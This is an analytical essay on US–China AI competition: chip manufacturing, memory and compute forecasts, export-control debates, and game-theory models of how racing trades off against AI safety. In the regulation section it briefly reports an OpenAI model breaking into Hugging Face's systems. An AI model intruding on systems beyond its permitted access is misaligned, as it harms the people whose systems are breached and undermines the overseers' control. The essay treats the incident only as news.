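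The compute ratio may also be worse for China than the scenario assumed. If China has 10% of the world's compute and pools two-thirds of it, the leading American developer, with 15–20% of the world's compute, has 2.2 to 3 times as much as the pool. China would then lag by six to eight months if compute grows fivefold a year, and by 11 to 14 months if it grows 2.5-fold.

A similar formula gives the time China would need to catch up in total compute. If the ratio of China's stock to America's grows by a factor *r* each year, a fivefold deficit closes in ln 5 / ln *r* years, which is 4.8 years if *r* is 1.4 and 8.8 years if *r* is 1.2. Counting from late 2026, China would catch up in 2031 at the faster rate and 2035 at the slower one. If the deficit is sevenfold, as Epoch AI's current shares imply, the dates are 2032 and 2037. The shares that the AI Futures Project now assumes imply an *r* of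 only about 1.1, which puts parity decades away.

The first formula overstates the lag if the follower can copy the leader. OpenAI had 5–10% of world compute and DeepSeek had 1%, so at fivefold annual growth the formula puts DeepSeek 12 to 17 months behind. But the best Chinese model was only about eight months behind at the end of 2025. Distillation, published methods and efficient design probably account for much of the difference. The formula also ignores how developers divide their chips between research, training and serving customers, and how well their software uses those chips. Because it treats capability as a function of compute alone, it can't account for a breakthrough that makes compute less important.

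A country's share of the total stock of chips can change quickly. If sales grow 2.5-fold each year, chips sold in the last twelve months make up 60% of all those ever sold. At that growth rate, a country that matched its rival's production from 2031 onward would nearly catch up in total stock by 2033. The balance in the early 2030s therefore depends mostly on how many chips China can make or buy around 2030.

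### Factories and yields

Huawei designs most of China's AI chips, and SMIC, the country's leading contract manufacturer, makes a growing share of them. SMIC can't buy EUV lithography machines, which print the finest patterns in one exposure. It uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines and makes each fine pattern in several exposures, which takes longer and creates more chances for error. According to Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly a twofold advantage through 2030.

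Defects ruin a larger share of large chips than of small ones. In an example from Epoch AI, a defect density that leaves 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips usable would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips usable. Huawei's 2025 flagship chip contained two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, that change would raise the share of usable pieces from about 18% to 35%.

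SMIC's capacity is growing. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that the company could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, while Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to make millions of Ascend dies. But other chips need the same capacity. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, planned to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, and Huawei's phone chips use the same family of processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Production is also slow. JP Morgan estimated that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

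### Huawei's designs

The Ascend 950 calculates about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. On the low-precision arithmetic that Nvidia's newer chips are optimised for, the B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950. Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend costs $20,000 and a B300 $40,000, which reduces the B300's advantage to about 3.4 times the performance per dollar. Huawei's first chip to approach Nvidia's B200, which dates from late 2024, will probably be the Ascend 970, planned for late 2028.

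Huawei compensates by linking more chips. In Nvidia's current racks, each of the 72 chips can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei planned to ship a system of 8,192 chips at the end of 2026, but distant chips in that system share slower connections. It can run a mixture-of-experts model well if the software keeps most traffic between nearby chips, but Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well it does this. Huawei's software is also years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

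The software for Huawei's chips should improve as more developers use it. Chinese developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to find the faults in Huawei's, and they will also show Huawei what its next designs need. These improvements would take a few years, so they would help China more if AGI arrives in 2032 than in 2027.

### Memory

HBM is currently the tightest constraint. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on Chinese memory makers, chiefly CXMT.

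Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's about 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, 430,000 use stockpiled or previously smuggled HBM, and 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. All 1.5 million chips together equal 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Google's supplier Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's own chips in the third quarter of 2026.

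Imports could make a large difference to China's computing power. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's output for the year. If Washington allowed Chinese companies to buy a million Blackwell chips, they would gain the computing power of about 2.3 million H100s.

SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. This estimate is probably too low because it excludes smuggled memory and chips that use slower memory. Another 750,000 of those slower chips, at today's performance, would add about 0.4 million H100-equivalents. Measured by memory speed, which often matters more for running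 a finished model, Huawei's output would be about 3% of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 assumes that China's capacity to make HBM grows 18-fold from the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12–18% of what Nvidia would make in 2028. If Nvidia's output stayed at its 2028 level and Huawei's grew 40% a year after 2030, Huawei would catch up in 2035 or 2036. Catching up would take longer if Nvidia kept growing.

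### Equipment and the EUV problem

China's long-term prospects depend on chipmaking machines. ASML needed decades to develop EUV lithography machines, which produce light by firing lasers at droplets of tin and deliver less than 1% of that light's energy to the wafer. Huawei reportedly had a prototype of a similar machine under test in 2025, and CSIS reported targets of 5-nanometre production in 2026 and volume production in 2027. Those dates now look much too early. Epoch AI, writing more than a year later, expects no Chinese EUV machines in production until after 2030.

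The record of SMEE, a Shanghai company founded more than 20 years ago to make lithography equipment, is another reason for caution about Chinese machines. In 2025 it still had almost no market share and had yet to deliver the kind of advanced DUV machine that SMIC imports from ASML. EUV machines are far harder to make. But past predictions that optical lithography and EUV would fail were wrong, so the date of a Chinese machine is hard to predict with much confidence.

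Huawei's alternative is to stack circuits vertically, which it calls LogicFolding. Two layers made with SMIC's existing process could hold almost as many transistors per square millimetre as one layer made with a much better process. Huawei is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and plans its first stacked Ascend AI chip for 2030. By 2031 it hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process. Most of the tools for bonding layers together fall outside US export controls. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of these tools, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. But large AI chips get much hotter than phone chips and have lower yields. Nvidia also expects to ship its own stacked chips, with denser layers, in 2028.

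| Date | Forecast or target | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Huawei makes about 1 million H100-equivalents with Chinese HBM | Epoch AI |
| Late 2028 | Huawei ships the Ascend 970, close to Nvidia's 2024 flagship | Huawei's plan, as assessed by Epoch AI |
| 2030 | Huawei makes 12–18 million H100-equivalents in an optimistic case | Epoch AI |
| 2031 | Stacked Huawei chips reach the density of a 1.4-nanometre process | Huawei's target |
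| 2031 | China has around 15% of world AI compute | Europe 2031 |
| Early 2030s | China makes large numbers of its own chips if enforcement stays weak | AI Futures Project |
| Late 2030s | China becomes independent in chips despite strict enforcement | AI Futures Project |

The forecast of a 15% share is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's output figures. If Huawei makes only a few percent as much compute as Nvidia, China can reach 15% of the world total only with large imports, widespread smuggling or high output from Huawei's Chinese competitors. The forecast therefore seems to depend on foreign chips continuing to reach China.

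### Electricity

China has far more room than the United States to power new data centres. China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51, according to the website *US vs China*. Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 gigawatts to spare by 2030. Much of the new capacity is solar and wind, which on average produce well below their maximum output.

Even so, China has power for many more chips than it can get. A data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity for 700,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. At that ratio, 400 gigawatts would supply about 250 million H100-equivalents. If Chinese chips needed four times as much power for the same work, that much power would still supply more than 60 million, over 20 times ChinaTalk's estimate of China's present stock.

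Cheap electricity does not save much money either. That data centre cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At an assumed eight cents per kilowatt-hour, running one H100-equivalent continuously costs about $1,100 a year, so free electricity would reduce the total cost over five years by only about a tenth.

The availability of electricity matters more than its price, because an American company can't use its chips without a grid connection. The AI Futures Project expected the United States to find enough electricity by 2027 or 2028, but didn't claim that it could do so into the 2030s. If shortages slow the growth of American computing power by then, China's growth rate will rise relative to America's even if Chinese factories do no better than planned.

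### When a control starts to matter

David Manheim argued in *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* (2025) that control of chip production has little effect on who wins. If AGI comes soon, new factories will open too late to affect the outcome. If AI develops gradually over a longer period, he thought, the gains will go to the countries that use AI most widely, and chips will go to the most profitable uses whoever makes them. Controls would then act much like a tax, raising the price of chips in China without keeping them out.

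Erich Grunewald, who researches chip policy, replied that Manheim had grouped together controls that take effect after very different delays. A company needs perhaps 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips and another 6 to 18 months to produce a model with them, so a restriction on chip sales in 2025 would begin to affect Chinese models around 2027. New restrictions on chipmaking equipment in 2025 would start to limit chip production in the late 2020s and Chinese models around 2030, and Grunewald expected the effects to last well into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

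Manheim accepted much of this and added a note to his post that export controls probably do matter, though he remained sceptical of chip production policy. He also pointed out that an effect that only begins in 2030 is no use to someone who expects AGI by then. He is right, but this also means that the case for equipment controls is stronger the later AGI is expected. If Congress passed an equipment law such as the proposed Match Act in December 2026, then with Grunewald's delay of about five years, it would begin to affect Chinese models around 2031 or 2032. That would be too late for AGI in 2027, but the first effects would coincide with AGI's arrival in the early 2030s.

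Another commenter who works on export policy thought that China could largely catch up in chip manufacturing after 2035 but probably not before. Manheim expected Chinese investment to swamp Western production by then. Grunewald doubted it, citing an industry forecast that China would spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, compared with about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan combined. The AI Futures Project was more optimistic about Chinese production, but only if enforcement stayed weak. It predicted large-scale production but did not claim that China would match the United States.

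The 2026 evidence favours the later date. Huawei's roadmap doesn't reach stacked AI chips until 2030, its memory supply starts from almost nothing, and it remains far behind Nvidia even in Epoch AI's optimistic case. Parity in total compute before 2035 looks unlikely unless the United States sells China a lot of chips or stops expanding its own supply. A pooled Chinese project that stays within a year of the American leader is much more plausible, because it needs only part of China's chips and can copy others' discoveries.

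Manheim's point about adoption still holds despite these figures. If the contest is mainly economic, a country that uses adequate AI throughout its factories could gain more than one with better models that its businesses rarely use. Compute would then matter less to prosperity, although running AI for a whole economy still takes a lot of it.

### Whether the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

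Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that the longer Washington denies China American chips, the more it speeds up the Chinese chip industry it wanted to prevent, and Futurum's *Escape Velocity* supports this argument. Market shares also seem to support it. AgentScout (2026) reports a CSIS analysis that shows Chinese companies' share of China's AI chip market rising from about 10% in 2023 to a projected 50% in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new AI compute, at least on paper.

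Market share is a poor measure of self-sufficiency because it also rises when sales of foreign chips fall. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. That gave Huawei 17% of the two companies' combined total. If Nvidia had delivered nothing, Huawei's share would have been 100% even if it had made no more chips. Epoch AI attributes Huawei's move past Nvidia to a pause in Nvidia's exports.

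Huawei's output has grown too, from 200,000 chips in 2024 to an estimated 800,000 in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026. But much of the increase depended on foreign components. A teardown of the leading 2025 model found processors made by TSMC, which Huawei had obtained by evading US controls, and memory from South Korea. The roughly 250,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 are better evidence of China's progress, as are the 750,000 with slower memory that Chinese factories could have supplied.

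Judging Huang's claim requires guessing what China would have done without the controls. Beijing already had a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and would have kept investing. But SMIC could have bought EUV machines, and Huawei could have continued ordering chips from TSMC. Chinese AI companies would have had less reason to put up with Huawei's software. China would probably have had a larger share of the world's compute and better factories, but a less complete supply chain of its own.

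Restricting Nvidia's sales to China gives Huawei customers, while restricting chipmaking machines and memory limits what Huawei can make for them. IFP, a Washington think tank that supports tighter controls, argues that Huawei can't meet existing demand and that Beijing will protect it from competition whatever the US allows. Beijing's refusal to let most of the US-approved H200s into the mainland supports the second claim. But Beijing may instead be avoiding dependence on Nvidia because it expects the US to change its mind again.

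Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House committee on China, described China's effort to localise nearly every major part of the chip supply chain in response to the export controls. That effort is expensive now and will bring most of its benefits in the 2030s, so Huang's argument is stronger if AGI arrives later. Up to about 2030, the controls almost certainly reduce China's compute on net. After that, their net effect is uncertain and depends mainly on whether Chinese makers of chipmaking tools succeed.

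### What could upset the projections

American spending could fall. Epoch AI put yearly investment in AI infrastructure close to $1 trillion, and the leading companies can't increase that many times over. If US compute grew by only 30% a year in the early 2030s while China's grew by 80%, the ratio of Chinese to US compute would rise by about 40% a year, closing a fivefold gap in roughly five years. China could therefore catch up without a breakthrough in lithography if the American boom ended.

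Technical change could also make the forecasts wrong. Models that need less memory bandwidth would relieve Huawei's worst shortage but would also help Nvidia. CSIS suggests that Beijing has reason to hide a breakthrough until it is ready for production, and that Washington might learn of it one or two years late.

A conflict over Taiwan would upset every forecast here more than any other event. Stanford HAI notes that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, so a war or blockade could stop most of the growth in American compute within months. A reader of *Why America Wins* complained that it left out a Chinese invasion, after which "all bets would be off". Replacing the factories would take years. TSMC announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in 2020 and took about five years to start production there, with an older process than its best one in Taiwan.

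China would suffer as well. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, though that figure covers the whole economy, of which AI is only a small part. SMIC would probably also lose the foreign parts and servicing that its machines need.

The United States would keep the chips it already had. Nvidia's 2028 output alone would equal more than five years of Huawei's production at the top of Epoch AI's optimistic range for 2030. But if new American supply stopped while Chinese factories kept working, the American advantage would shrink every year. If war came in 2027, China would have very little chip production of its own. By 2032, it could have a substantial chip industry, and the United States could have several more advanced plants on its own soil.

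## How a closer rival and a later finish change the incentive to race

If Chinese developers stay within a year of the American leader until AGI arrives, both sides will have to decide how cautious to be when caution could mean falling behind. Game theorists study this problem with small mathematical models of a race. The models leave out most of the complications of the US–China contest, but they help show which assumptions make a close race dangerous.

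### A race in which caution costs time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI then works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

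A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards that rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to it. If the follower holds back, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. The follower therefore holds back as long as

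*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*. With any more caution, it would tempt the follower to overtake. At an enmity of 0.8, the results for a wide and a narrow gap are:

| | Wide gap | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's advantage (Δ) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Leader's safety (Δ/*e*) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
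| Chance of disaster | 25% | 75% |
| Follower's payoff from holding back | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Follower's payoff from overtaking | just under 0.15 | just under 0.05 |

The model's gap can be roughly converted into months, because a gap of 1 equals the advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If dropping every precaution would save a developer a year, a six-month lead is a gap of 0.5, and at an enmity of 0.8 the leader's safety would be about 0.63. If it would save only three months, the same lead is a gap of 2 and the leader can maintain complete safety. Whether six months is dangerously close therefore depends on how much time a developer can save by dropping precautions, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

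Every team in this model has the same enmity, so a leader with several rivals has to consider only the second-ranked team. Several American companies are closer to the front than any Chinese company is, so a shrinking Chinese lag would not change the leader's choice as long as that order held. If enmities differ, however, the leader has to keep *s* below Δ/*e* for each rival separately, and a more distant rival can limit safety more than a closer one. An American company 0.2 behind with an enmity of 0.2 would not force the leader to give up any safety, while a Chinese company 0.6 behind with an enmity of 0.9 would hold the leader's safety to about 0.67.

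### Fear of losing, and knowledge of the other side

Lower enmity makes the race safer. At a gap of 0.2, reducing enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 raises the leader's safety from 0.25 to 0.5, the same gain as doubling the gap. The formula uses the follower's enmity, because the leader gives up safety to stay ahead of a rival who is afraid of losing. An American leader could therefore be more careful if Beijing found the prospect of an American victory more tolerable.

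This also complicates the case for holding a rival back. If export controls doubled both the gap and China's fear of an American victory, the leader's safety would not change.

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less about each other. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than willingness to take risks. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

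| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own, because they can't tell when a small cut in safety would win. The abstract's broader claim, that danger keeps rising the more teams know, is true in the first row but not in the second, where teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

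The US and Chinese governments are probably closest to the right-hand column. Benchmarks, government tests and open-weight releases give each side a fair idea of the other's public models, though not of its unreleased ones. More secrecy would not necessarily help, because it makes agreements between rivals harder to reach, as the paper acknowledges.

### Two later models, and when closeness is safer

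In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. The danger depends on how far the more advanced company has gone beyond a safety threshold, which rises as safety research progresses. The paper responds to Dario Amodei's September 2026 proposal to "pace the frontier", which means slowing capabilities so that safety work can catch up.

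Pacing becomes easier to sustain if the danger is greater, safety research moves faster or the companies care more about the future. At intermediate levels of danger, however, two outcomes are stable. Either both companies race or both hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Better safety research doesn't remove the racing outcome, even when it advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

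*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result. A country that believes coming second would be infinitely bad races however large the possible catastrophe is, even though investors facing a risky and irreversible project normally do better to wait. If the rival will build AGI anyway and is just as likely to cause a disaster, the country faces the same risk of disaster whether or not it races, so only the difference between winning and losing affects its choice. This argument fails if holding back makes the rival less likely to build AGI, or more careful when it does.

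A closer race can also be safer in some cases. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that AI might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to dominate everyone else, only if the owner is far ahead. A country at capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A close follower would then have less to fear from losing. If narrowing the gap from 0.6 to 0.2 also reduced enmity from 0.8 to 0.2, the leader's safety in the 2013 model would rise from 0.75 to 1.

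A close follower also has less reason to sabotage the leader's datacentres before it's too late. All of this assumes that a small lead stays small. If a fast intelligence explosion widened the lead, a close follower would have as much to fear as a distant one.

### What a later finish does

Two governments that will deal with each other for many years can punish cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the usual argument for racing with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries get 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They stress that only the order of these numbers matters.

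Suppose the two countries face this choice every year, and each will race forever once the other has done so. Let δ be the weight a government gives next year's payoff relative to this year's. Restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, and cheating is worth 4 now plus 2δ/(1 − δ) later. Restraint is at least as good when

δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 0.5.

In general, the numerator is the gain from cheating once and the denominator is the difference between racing alone and racing together.

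The expected date of AGI affects δ, because a government cares less about future dealings if it thinks there may not be any. Suppose it values next year 95% as much as this year. If it sees a 10% chance each year that AGI arrives and ends the relationship, δ is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, and restraint can last. If it sees a 50% chance, δ is about 0.48 and restraint breaks down. A later expected date therefore gives the two governments more reason to keep an agreement. Uncertainty about the date also helps. If both knew the final year, neither would have a reason to hold back in that year. Restraint the year before would then go unrewarded, so neither would have a reason to hold back that year either, and so on back to the start.

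But this calculation treats AGI only as the end of the game and leaves out the prize for reaching it first. Take δ = 0.9, so that permanent restraint is worth 30 and cheating is worth 22. Now suppose that a year of racing while the other side holds back brings a 10% chance of a permanent victory, worth *V*. Cheating is then worth 4 + 0.9 × 18 + 0.1*V*, which exceeds 30 once *V* is above 98. If the chance of victory is 50%, *V* only has to exceed 34, barely more than the value of permanent restraint. The loser can't punish a winner who has already taken control, so the threat of punishment that sustained the agreement no longer works.

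An agreement might therefore hold through the late 2020s and fail when AGI looks close, because a year's head start is most likely to settle the contest then. A longer timeline would let the two governments practice restraint while it is easy, but it would not make restraint any easier in the last year before AGI.

A later finish also gives the follower more time to benefit from neglecting safety. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with a set number of steps, in which a developer that ignores safety moves faster and spends nothing on precautions. If skipping precautions let a developer progress 20% faster than a leader who is six months ahead, it would catch up in 30 months. Starting from late 2026, it would draw level in mid-2029, which is too late if AGI arrives in 2027 but early enough if it arrives in 2032. A Chinese developer that skipped precautions might therefore win the longer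 race.

The incentive to race depends largely on who would suffer from an accident. In the main version of the 2019 model, only the careless developer bears the risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the 2013 model assumes a disaster is equally bad for everyone. A developer that expects to suffer most from its own accidents has a selfish reason to be careful, and a long race gives it more chances to have an accident. A leaked model or a failed product would hurt its developer most, but a loss of control over superhuman AI would not.

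In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers compete for a final prize but also earn money from intermediate products in every round, divided according to their speed. The more rounds there are, the smaller the prize is relative to these earnings. A race lasting until 2032 would therefore look more like ordinary competition for most of its length, although faster developers would still earn more.

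### Whether China is racing to AGI

All these models assume that both sides want to finish first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing strictly, as making decisions about frontier AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. China's published plans, which barely mention AGI, don't meet that definition. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

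Xi Jinping has taken a similar position in public. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he promoted open-source AI, offered help to developing countries and said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). His remarks are weak evidence of his intentions, because a country that is behind gains from sharing whether or not it hopes to win.

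Governments' actions are better evidence of a race than their announcements. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no AGI race was under way because governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between companies and countries, and many of the best models were open-weight. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) noted that neither the US nor China has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They also think that Washington's repeated loosening of chip controls is hard to reconcile with the idea that the US is consistently racing.

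These points are convincing about governments but much less so about companies. The leading American companies say they want to build AGI, and so do some Chinese ones. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng described AGI as his company's destination in a 2024 interview. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said AGI was only a starting point and artificial superintelligence the eventual goal. Stating such ambitions helps attract staff and investors, so the companies may not mean them quite literally. But a race model can apply without a national plan, provided developers badly want to be first and can save time by taking risks.

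Beijing's priorities could also change well before AGI arrives in the early 2030s. The current Five-Year Plan runs to 2030, so officials will probably be writing the next one as AGI approaches, if the longer forecasts are right. By then they will know whether AI has sped up research inside American companies as much as METR's report on Anthropic suggests. They may also have enough Chinese chips for a large national project, which would have been hard to get in 2026. Such a project would be easier to argue for if a Chinese company had taken the lead, even briefly.

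American behaviour could have the same effect. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe the United States is racing. Beijing could also distrust American restraint. In September 2026, during the American debate over whether to slow AI down, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted experts who thought both sides wanted to contain China and preserve US dominance. The Russian state outlet Sputnik repeated their comments in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Both outlets have political reasons to promote this view, but if Chinese officials share it, even a sincere American slowdown would do little to reduce their fear of losing.

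### Chinese progress as an argument against regulation

US politicians cited competition with China to argue against AI rules even before the gap became as narrow as it is now. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws told Congress that the United States would lose the race without it. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, collects many such statements from politicians and companies in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). OpenAI, for example, told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri calls the underlying idea the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to stay ahead.

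The argument became more prominent in 2026 as Chinese models improved. In July, after an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Trump said his administration was considering controls on AI but that the US had to stay ahead of China (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*). The following month, soon after Kimi K3's release, officials were warning that Chinese companies were quickly closing the gap, according to Mint's *How America’s dizzying AI strategy plays into China’s hands*. They were also considering a ban on Chinese models.

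In September, when Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all supported a slower pace, Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that whoever won AI would win overall. Reporter.gr's *Κόντρα στο ρεύμα ο Τραμπ* reported that David Sacks, who designed the administration's light-touch approach to AI, instead told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop pretending they needed Washington's permission. Amodei had specifically asked for an antitrust exemption so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Sacks's answer doesn't deal with the problem in the models, because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to another American company.

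Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, argues that the president refuses to slow AI down because he sees it as a central contest with China, and adds that his allies consider the safety warnings exaggerated or self-serving. Later that month, Trump said at the White House that the race would have a winner and a loser, and no such thing as second place (MK.ru, *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа*, 2026).

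Two months later, Trump took the same position in China. On 19 November, he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" and that the United States would not allow anything to "control or stifle" it, according to Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*. He also said that Americans had to be careful about its "bad elements". Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* noted that he spoke days after his own government had restricted Chinese companies' access to chips abroad. The two policies are consistent, because someone who wants to win a race has reason to avoid rules that slow his own side and to support rules that slow the other.

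In the 2013 model, the belief that there is no second place makes the race less safe if the follower shares it. At a gap of 0.2, raising the follower's enmity from 0.4 to 1 lowers the leader's safety from 0.5 to 0.2. Trump's words would do this kind of harm mainly by persuading Beijing that it could not accept an American victory.

### What a safety rule would cost

The risk a rule poses to the American lead depends on how much it slows development. Suppose a company takes six months to develop each model and a new law adds a month of testing before release. If the company works on its next model during that month, each release comes a month late but research continues at full speed. A six-month lead in public releases shrinks to five months and then stops shrinking.

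If all development had to stop during testing, the company would lose about 1.7 months of progress a year. A rival that kept to the old pace would then close a six-month gap in three and a half years. Repeated pauses would reduce the US lead only slightly if AGI arrived in 2027, but they could eliminate it by 2032. A longer timeline therefore strengthens the argument against rules that stop development, but not the argument against rules that companies can follow while they keep working.

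Even the higher figure is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes Chinese companies would keep their pace. They learn a lot from American models, so slower American progress would slow them down too. Well-designed rules might also slow companies less than they fear. Abiri argues that clear rules can speed up development by reducing uncertainty, although much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation, which may be a poor guide to frontier AI.

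Abiri's stronger argument is that it makes no sense to give up safety permanently for a lead that disappears within months. He points out that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Percentage gaps exaggerate how fast China is catching up, but his conclusion also holds if China stays six months behind. American officials see a narrow gap as a reason to hurry, while Abiri sees it as proof that hurrying achieves very little.

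### The case against racing, and the replies

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to show that racing is a bad idea even for a selfish country. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma and change the payoffs in two steps:

| Payoff to a country when | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing looks attractive | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| They count the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
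| They also doubt that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first change reflects several kinds of catastrophe, including an AI takeover, misuse of AI by whoever controls it, and a preventive war. Technical work on making AI obey its developers addresses only AI takeover. The others also require laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build however good the AI is. A race leaves less time both to build these and to do technical safety work. If capabilities advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models and use it in their work before the next one replaces it.

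The second change reflects doubts about how much the winner would gain, since a rival could steal the winning model, sabotage the project or stay close enough to avoid being dominated. The two authors conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because even a small chance that the rival will race makes racing the better choice. In the last row, a country that races gets as much as one that holds back if its rival doesn't race, and more if its rival does. Mutual restraint becomes more stable only if racing alone is worth less than restraint. If racing alone were worth 2.5, for example, a country should hold back as long as it thought the chance of its rival racing was below one in three. Racing alone could well be worth less than restraint, since a lone racer might also lose control of its AI or provoke an attack, but the table doesn't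 account for this.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely instead on the claim that a country can influence whether its rival races. If the United States races, China is more likely to conclude that it must race as well. If the United States holds back, it can still use deterrence and agreements to discourage China from racing. They don't say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, because they consider that certainty unrealistic.

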